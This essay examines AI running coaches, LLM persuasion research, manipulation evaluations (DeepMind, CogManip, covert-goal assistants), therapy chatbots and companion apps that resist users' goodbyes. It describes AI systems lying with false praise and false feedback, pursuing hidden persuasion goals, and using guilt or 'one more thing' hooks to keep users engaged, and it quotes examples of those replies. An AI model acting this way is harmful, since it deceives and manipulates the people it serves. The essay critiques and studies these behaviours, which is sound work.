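Athletes pace themselves partly to stay within their physical limits, and false feedback interferes with this. In the 2012 experiment, the deceived riders rated their exertion at 19.6 on a scale that ends at 20, compared with 18.2 when they rode alone. *Increased Fatigue Response to Augmented Deceptive Feedback during Cycling Time Trial* (Ducrocq, 2017) found that a 2% deception also left riders more fatigued. Their loss of muscle force after the ride was 14% greater than after racing an accurate rival, and the loss in their ability to activate the muscle fully was 28% greater. By contrast, the riders in *Deception Improves Time Trial Performance in Well-trained Cyclists without Augmented Fatigue* went 5.8 seconds faster with no sign of extra fatigue in the muscles or nerves.

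Even if the extra fatigue is real, it probably did these men little harm. They were trained cyclists doing short rides on stationary bikes while researchers monitored them. Mara runs alone on roads, and her coach can't detect a sore shin. If it tells her that she is running slower than she is, she may speed up despite pain that should make her stop. The lie is most dangerous for the people a remote coach knows least about, such as beginners, people in hot weather and anyone with an injury they haven't mentioned.

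### Whether general consent is enough

The cyclists in the 2012 study gave written consent, but the researchers had told them that the study was testing how consistent their times were. An ethics committee had approved the project, the deception was small and brief, and the researchers explained it to all the men once the experiment was over. A company that hides a sentence about "motivational feedback" in its AI coach's terms of service offers users none of these protections.

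The coach might instead ask, "May I sometimes give you inaccurate feedback to help you perform better?" Some runners would say yes, and their consent would carry some weight. But a yes this broad has the same weakness as a ticked "Do whatever it takes". The runner may have imagined a slightly faster rival in a sprint session, not a false report that her shin problem is common and harmless. She also can't withdraw her consent to a particular lie if she doesn't know the coach is telling it. And she has reason to doubt every number on her screen, including the ones she would use to choose a safe race pace.

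Narrower consent avoids most of this. Mara could agree to let her virtual rival run up to 2% faster than its label, but only in interval sessions. The coach would never alter her own times, heart rate or distance, would drop the trick whenever she mentioned pain, and would show her the real figures after each session. She would know what kind of lie to expect but not when, which might preserve some of the effect. No experiment has tested this arrangement.

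A coach would need a reason to prefer false feedback to honesty, since Jones and colleagues got the same improvement by truthfully telling riders that their rival was 2% faster than their best. Someone preparing for a half marathon gains very little from an extra 1% in an ordinary training session. The case for deception is stronger with an elite track cyclist who has asked to be deceived and has a doctor nearby.

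### Mara's false praise

The third reply to Mara was, "You've been one of the most consistent runners I coach this month." After two missed runs this is almost certainly false, and the coach can see that from its own records.

If Mara believes the praise, she learns the wrong thing about her training. She may conclude that two missed runs hardly matter and skip tomorrow's, in which case the lie has failed even as motivation. Or she may run in order to remain one of the consistent ones. She then has a reputation to protect, like the children the experimenters called smart, and that gives her a reason to keep quiet about her shin. If she doesn't believe the praise, she has learned that her coach says nice things regardless of the facts, and she will trust it less when it praises her for something real.

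The praise is manipulation by trickery, and Mara has never agreed to it. It lacks even the modest evidence that supports the cyclists' false rival. It feels kinder than the guilt message, but neither reply addresses why she wants to stay in.

The coach could encourage her without lying. If her records support this, it might say, "You've missed two, but you've finished every long run since February, and those matter most for a half marathon. What's going on with tomorrow?" This praises something she did and can do again, puts the missed runs in proportion, and gives her a chance to mention the shin.

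A language model trained on users' approval might give false feedback without anyone intending it, but this is one of the easier faults to catch. Before sending a message, the software can check any claim about a runner's consistency, pace or progress against her training log, and have the model rewrite the message if the claim doesn't match.

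## How language models persuade

Checking a coach's claims against a training log can stop it from lying, but a coach can also steer a runner using only true statements. Language models are very good at this. Most of the evidence comes from studies of political persuasion, in which researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them discuss it with a model instructed to change their minds, and then ask again.

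### What makes a model persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

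The researchers also measured how much different changes to the models and their instructions added.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts changes of opinion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
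| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The second row is the most relevant to coaching. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the program sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A coaching company could build a similar selector from its own users' conversations.

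The persuasive models all made a lot of factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two subtler approaches, recasting an argument in terms of the person's own moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Deep canvassers listen without judging and ask about people's own experience, so deep canvassing was probably the tested strategy closest to motivational interviewing. It may have done worse because the models did it badly.

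Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the later version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. With every setting chosen to maximize persuasion, the models moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy dropped slightly and it became no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing the errors as a by-product. A model that has to produce more than twenty claims in a short chat presumably runs out of good ones.

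Persuasiveness also varies between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements and found that the models were more persuasive. Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven and Grok the least.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Elite debaters are a harder test of AI persuasion than an advertisement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 of them, including four world champions, to argue by text about UK policies. The debaters helped choose which positions to defend, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

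The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI, and nineteen professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI, including what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They improved a little, but the AI was still more persuasive.

The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

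In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

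### Eight weeks of covert argument

The participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against the user's own position, and only when the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued with them openly.

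One open conversation shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. On a fuller measure of opinion, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But people whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up weren't persuaded more. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. Passing remarks may be a weak way to persuade.

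People who used the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation could clearly tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their minds. So influence can work without being hidden, and labelling a message as persuasion may do little to weaken it.

AI coaches may have more influence than this experiment suggests. A general chatbot discusses the economy only when someone brings it up, but an AI running coach talks about running every day, at the user's request. This is closer to the open conversation, repeated for months. Nobody in these experiments received a full argument every day, so the results can't show whether the effects would add up or whether people would learn to ignore the arguments.

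### From political opinions to exercise and work

Mara already thinks running is good for her, so her coach needs to affect what she does tomorrow morning. Success at changing people's opinions is a poor guide to success at changing their behaviour.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

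| What the model did | Increase in petition signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combined all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Helped people plan how they would act | 21.2 |
| Built up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Gave facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The differences between strategies were too modest to give coaches a recipe. But in the experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Mara is like the second group, so asking "What time are you going, and which route?" would probably help her more than another fact about aerobic fitness. This fits the Bloom trial, in which people mostly credited the weekly plan with keeping them accountable.

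Signing a petition is still much easier than running. The only task in these experiments that took repeated effort was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise more money. A persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one of the eight petitions. Bloom's language model likewise improved people's attitudes more than their activity. A model that strongly affects people's survey answers may therefore have very little effect on how far they run.

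The results are even harder to apply to paid work. Participants in these studies could ignore the model without consequence, but a worker may follow advice she finds unconvincing because she thinks her manager will notice if she doesn't.

Some more direct evidence about personal advice comes from a UK AI Security Institute study by Luettgau and colleagues. As *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises it, people reported following an AI's advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. According to the study's title, as cited in *Position* (2026), the advice did not improve their well-being. If that is right, a coach that measures its success by how often users follow its advice could score very well without helping them.

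People don't follow advice blindly, though. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. People may be better at spotting a weak argument than a false fact because they can judge an argument without looking anything up.

### Google DeepMind's measurements of manipulation

A persuasive model isn't necessarily manipulative. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation itself in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India.

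Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The policy questions were real, but the researchers had invented the investment funds and the supplements. People gave an initial opinion and then learned more in one of three ways:

- Some talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting the riskier of two funds, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics.
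- Others talked to a model with the same sort of goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- The rest read a set of static cards, which also favoured one option.

Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. They could, for example, sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or commit part of their expected bonus.

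Akbulut and colleagues estimated process harm by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. They separately estimated outcome harm, the damage that follows if the influence works, from how often people changed their beliefs or acted.

The model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies, and the model given only a covert goal used them in 8.8%. The results for people's beliefs and money are below, where "strengthened" means that people moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

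| What people did | Cards | Covert goal only | Instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened their choice | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested their extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened their preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
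| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance and policy, talking to either model generally had more effect than reading the cards. Across all 12 outcomes, including the petitions and requests for advice, the instructions to manipulate made a statistically significant difference in only three. A model could therefore use manipulative tactics more than three times as often and usually be no more successful.

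The exceptions matter for coaching, because two of the three were in health. There, the model instructed to manipulate changed more preferences than the model given only a covert goal. Manipulation may work better on health decisions, or the covert-goal model may have performed poorly. People rated it as repetitive and less helpful than the other health model, and it strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules made both health models follow their instructions closely.

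Health also showed the weakest effects overall, partly because the health cards were unusually convincing. They were reviews from a focus group, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' views on the finance cards. So the low figures don't show that health decisions are naturally resistant to influence. The participants also had no existing relationship with the model, and it wasn't helping them reach a real health goal.

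### Why guilt went with less change

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so when it had disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

These correlations don't establish that guilt trips fail. A model may turn to guilt because someone is already resisting, just as a basketball coach may shout because the team is already losing. The researchers also tested many combinations of cues and outcomes without correcting for the chance of false positives, and they didn't count cues in the finance or health conversations. The counts are uncertain too, because the language model that made them agreed with human raters on 57% of a set of difficult cases, although it did much better on clear ones.

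The benchmark *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios and scored 15 manipulation strategies. Emotional blackmail had the strongest association with weak resistance from the user. But GPT-4o both played the user and judged the manipulation and resistance, so the result could easily reflect how GPT-4o simulates reactions to guilt rather than how people react. DeepMind's study is better evidence on this question because it used real participants, even with all the problems above.

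CogManip is more useful for comparing models. Four of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored clearly higher for manipulation than the rest. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as those four but scored lower, so Yue and colleagues suggest that training can produce a capable model that manipulates less. Flattery was among the most common strategies, while flatly denying facts and doubling down on a falsehood never appeared in 13,000 conversations. A developer who tests only for crude tactics could therefore miss most of the manipulation.

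### Hidden goals

If tactics often add little, the goal behind the conversation may matter more. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a smaller experiment with 233 people. Participants faced hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing from the problem, venting and self-blame.

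Some people consulted a neutral assistant, some consulted one that secretly promoted a harmful option, and others consulted one with the same sort of secret goal and a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the neutral assistant and 42% with either assistant that had a secret goal. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with either assistant that had a secret goal. The paper gives conflicting figures for the neutral assistant in the financial scenarios, 28% and 36%.

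Most people still described the assistants with secret goals as helpful. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when their assistant used the tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the secret goal. So the tactics may have made the influence easier to notice without making it more effective.

Together with the DeepMind results, this suggests that banning guilt trips and false urgency isn't enough to make a coach safe. A company could remove all of these from its coach's messages and still give the coach the goal of getting people to log more runs. The coach would be more pleasant, but it might push Mara towards a bad decision just as effectively.

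Counting cues would miss this kind of hidden influence. In the DeepMind study, the model with only a covert goal secretly promoted one option throughout the conversation, yet 91% of its replies contained none of the eight cues. If manipulation is hidden influence, the whole conversation was manipulative.

### Personalisation and inferred weaknesses

After a few months, an AI coach knows a great deal about a person, but the evidence is mixed on whether such knowledge makes a model more persuasive. In the large UK experiments, personalisation added 0.4 points to an average effect of 8.5, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Matz and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that messages AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political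 persuasion* (Petrova, PsyPost, 2026) describes research in which neither customised messages nor long conversations did better than one basic argument. The result for conversations also conflicts with the finding that GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in a written message.

Some of this disagreement may arise because "personalisation" covers very different things. In the UK experiments, the models typically had someone's starting opinion and their explanation of it, sometimes with details such as age and party. This might help a model choose a relevant argument, but a good argument about rail policy probably works for most people. Mara's coach may know that she calls herself a quitter when she is tired and that she agrees to almost anything late at night. It could use this to press her late at night or bring up quitting, without improving its argument.

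Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options. The result is tentative, because the researchers looked at many traits in a small group and self-esteem didn't stand out in the emotional scenarios. It is still a reason to worry, because a runner with low self-esteem may say so every week, and an AI coach could pick up on it without a questionnaire.

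None of these experiments tested a model that works out someone's weakness over months and then uses it, so the small effect of personalisation in politics offers little reassurance. A developer can act without waiting for that experiment, because a coach has very few good uses for a list of when someone finds it hard to say no. If it knows that Mara is hard on herself after a missed run, it should use this only to be more careful with her.

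### Mara's one-sided argument

The fourth reply gives four reasons to run and none to rest. All four are true, and the reply contains none of the eight cues that DeepMind counted. It also resembles what language models do best, which is to produce many relevant facts quickly. Mara would have to answer it at ten at night, with perhaps one reason of her own, such as a sore shin. The coach's list would look stronger because it is longer, even if her shin mattered more than all four of its reasons.

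Whether the argument works probably depends on why she is hesitating. If she agrees that she should run but doesn't feel like it, more facts may have little effect, as the petition experiments suggest. The message may be most persuasive if she is unsure whether her shin is bad enough to justify a rest, but that is also when it is most likely to hurt her, because one-sided facts could lead her to the wrong decision.

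A one-sided argument isn't always manipulative. Nobody expects a debater to make the other side's case, and if Mara had asked for reasons to get out of bed, four reasons would have been a fair answer. But she told her coach that she might skip a run, and she would expect it to consider whether she should skip it. When the coach doesn't mention rest, she can reasonably assume that it found no good reason to rest.

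The coach doesn't know about her shin, so it isn't hiding the injury from her. But it does know that she has missed two runs and is hesitating over a third, which is a common enough sign of injury or exhaustion. Not mentioning that possibility is careless if the coach never considered it, and manipulative if the coach chose its reasons because they would get her running. The omission is a milder wrong than the false praise, because everything the coach tells her is true and she can still bring up the shin herself.

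A better reply would give the strongest reason on each side: "Tomorrow's run would get you back into a routine, but if you're sore or worn out, a rest day will do more for your race. How are you feeling?" This is also shorter, so Mara has less to argue with. To catch a one-sided reply before it reaches her, a developer could have the model write the best case for resting and then check whether the draft omits any part of that case that might change her decision.

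## Attachment to therapy-style and companion apps

Most people in the persuasion experiments talked to a model only once, but Mara has talked to her coach almost every day for months and may now care about its approval. Therapists rely on this kind of bond to help people change, but the makers of companion apps, chatbots sold as friends or partners, can use it to keep people talking.

### The working alliance

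Psychotherapists call the useful part of the relationship between client and therapist the working alliance. In Edward Bordin's 1979 account, the alliance is strong when they agree on the goal, agree on what each will do to reach it, and trust each other. Clients who report a strong alliance tend to get better results, although some may think well of their therapist because they are already improving.

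A chatbot can evoke something similar. *The Digital Mirror*, an article on generative AI in mental health care, points to its memory, its constant availability and its consistent, non-judgmental manner. These features reinforce each other. Someone who doesn't fear the chatbot's judgement tells it more than she would tell a person. The app stores part of what she said and adds it to the language model's instructions before the next conversation, so the chatbot can ask how her job interview went. She feels known and tells it more. Confiding is one of the main ways people grow close to each other.

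People can become attached to a companion app while knowing that it is software. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares these apps with the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Children and adults became very attached to these toys even though they knew the creatures weren't alive. Michal Luria, a researcher whom Karpas interviewed, says that nearly all chatbot users know they are talking to AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. If she is right, regular reminders that the chatbot is AI, which many American state bills would require, won't do much to reduce attachment.

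The Tamagotchi shows that people become attached to things they look after, not only to things that comfort them. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School includes both kinds of attachment in his explanation of companion apps, described in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. A chatbot can appeal to a person's wish for comfort by listening to their troubles, and to their wish to give comfort by saying it is lonely.

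A stronger bond with a chatbot doesn't always come with a better result. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed people using Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Users reported a stronger alliance with Ash after four weeks if they had used it on more days, started more sessions, sent more messages or talked for longer at a time. Their functioning was associated mainly with regular use, so longer conversations were not clearly linked to coping better.

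### The Therabot trial

The best-known test of a therapy-style app that runs on generative AI took place at Dartmouth College, where researchers had been developing the chatbot Therabot since 2019. They trained it on therapy conversations that experts wrote for it in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults through online advertisements. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four, and 104 to a waiting list.

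Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved significantly more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users had average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include improvement that would have happened without the app. On the depression questionnaire, the waiting-list group's improvement was more than 40% as large as the Therabot group's.

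Participants rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, about the same as clients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate their alliance with a therapist. They sent an average of 260 messages over roughly six hours of use, often began conversations themselves, and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, said the team hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". The trial had no group with a human therapist, so the ratings can only be compared with those from other studies, where people had chosen a different kind of help.

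Researchers also checked Therabot's conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. A company that releases a similar chatbot without this supervision can't assume it will get the same results. In July 2026, Therabot was still in beta testing, with more trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring it to market.

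### What a waiting list leaves open

A waiting list shows how people would have changed with time alone. It can't separate the effect of an app's therapy from the effects of things like daily prompts, attention, the hope of getting better, and six hours spent putting feelings into words. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting the app, which may discourage them or lead them to put off seeking other help. The Therabot trial therefore can't show that the alliance made anyone better, or that Therabot's training made it more useful than an ordinary chatbot. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to compare Therabot with another activity and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

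A larger trial has the same weakness. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to a waiting list or to Flourish, a wellness app in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks with users and suggests activities. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

By the end, the Flourish group reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness had also fallen slightly more, and their sense of belonging had risen. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the significant results were close to the usual threshold, and the two lead authors work for the company that makes the app. The loneliness result is still interesting because Sunnie encourages people to do things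 with others, such as complimenting someone. Cachia and colleagues suspect that both the chatbot and these activities helped.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled earlier trials. Across ten studies with 1,301 people, CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did, though the effect varied a lot between studies. The chatbots made practically no difference to anxiety in eight studies with 1,161 people. Therabot's result for anxiety therefore looks unusually good and needs to be replicated.

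An ordinary chatbot is a better comparison for a therapy chatbot than a waiting list, because it can help separate the value of the therapeutic method from the value of having something to talk to. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But the study was a pilot with about 60 people in each group, too few to reliably detect a modest difference between the two chatbots.

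These trials make a fair case for careful use of therapy-style apps, especially for depression and for people who would otherwise get no help. They are much weaker evidence that the user's bond with the app is what helps.

### When users say goodbye

Therapists expect their clients to leave eventually, but a company that sells advertising or subscriptions loses money when people leave. The Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to end a conversation.

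People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. In data from three chatbots, about 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore detect when someone wants to stop, most often with the people who talk to it most.

The researchers tested the six most-downloaded companion apps they identified, including Flourish as a contrast. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot, and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies.

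PolyBuzz answered manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The paper's headline rate of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Because no real users were leaving in this test and four exchanges aren't enough to form much of a relationship, the replies seem to be the apps' normal behaviour towards near-strangers.

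De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

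| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people then sent | Seconds they stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
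| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people longer than a plain farewell. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more activity after the goodbye, which is correct for the number of messages but makes the effect sound more dramatic than it was. People told they might miss something sent between three and four messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

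### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers asked people how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Expected enjoyment explained none of the extra activity, and guilt had no measurable role. With all five tactics, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, people replied politely, sometimes even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them. One person told a chatbot that said it was afraid of being alone, "You have been more than enough."

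Some of this extra conversation may have had little to do with manipulation. Unlike the plain farewell, the other replies called for an answer, and people almost automatically respond "What is it?" to "I want to say one more thing." The experiments didn't include an honest question, such as "Before you go, shall I move Thursday's session?", so it is hard to know how many of the extra messages people would have sent to any chatbot that kept the conversation open.

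A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether "one more thing" works better after a longer acquaintance. It was equally effective after five minutes and after 15, so the most effective tactic in the study needs hardly any attachment. Guilt may depend more on attachment. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people usually feel guilty towards those they are close to, and nobody in the experiments had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes.

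People who read the needy and coercive replies were much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not significantly increase any of these reactions. This is worrying because a company that watched only usage and complaints would conclude that its most effective tactic was harmless.

De Freitas told Karpas that people aren't very good at noticing this tactic. His own data suggest they notice it at least somewhat, since readers rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but they didn't mind enough to leave. Noticing may still help them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a newer summary of the research, adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they think the chatbot means to manipulate them.

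### Why Flourish let people go

Flourish's score of zero shows that a friendly chatbot can say goodbye without pressing the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues expected this result, because Flourish aims at well-being and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as to profit. Flourish was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time of the test.

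The business model is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't closely fit the results for the other apps. Replika carried no advertising, yet it was more than twice as manipulative as Chai, which had ads and was the least manipulative of the five. The characters may also matter, since the researchers picked popular ones at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a jealous or clingy character will behave that way when someone leaves. Sunnie has one personality, which psychologists designed. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies came from the developers' instructions, training, or something nobody intended.

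De Freitas also advises Flourish and holds shares in it, as Cachia and colleagues disclose. The goodbye paper doesn't mention this. His connection to the company doesn't make the zero result wrong, and two people agreed on all 200 replies, but a researcher with no stake in any of the apps should repeat the test.

Repeating the study would be more informative now because Flourish's business has changed. The company sells subscriptions in Apple's App Store, including a weekly one at $4.99 and annual ones at up to $95.99, and advertises the long-term memory of its chatbot, Sunnie. If Sunnie still lets users leave without pressuring them to stay, the app's purpose and design probably matter more than whether it charges.

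### Loneliness as cause and effect

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is more serious than a few extra messages at bedtime, which do little harm. A dependent user needs the chatbot in order to feel all right and copes badly without it. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, some users reported reactions resembling grief.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) is the largest recent survey of companion users. It covers 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". An app's official purpose is therefore a poor guide to what people use it for, which may also be true of coaching apps.

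People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or their chats. The gap was wider for people who gave companionship as their main purpose and confided more, while among the other users, confiding more went with slightly higher well-being. This contrast didn't appear when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions, so it is less certain than the overall link.

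Stanford University (2026) said in its announcement that the study showed opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The paper's claims are more cautious because the researchers surveyed people only once and can't tell whether people opened up to chatbots before or after they began to feel worse.

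Some of the link surely comes from the kind of people who seek out a companion. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, and they confided in it more. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. It is much more likely that distress led many of these people to confide than that confiding caused their distress. Even so, the chatbots didn't appear to make up for a lack of friends. People with small social networks had lower well-being whether or not they used a chatbot for company.

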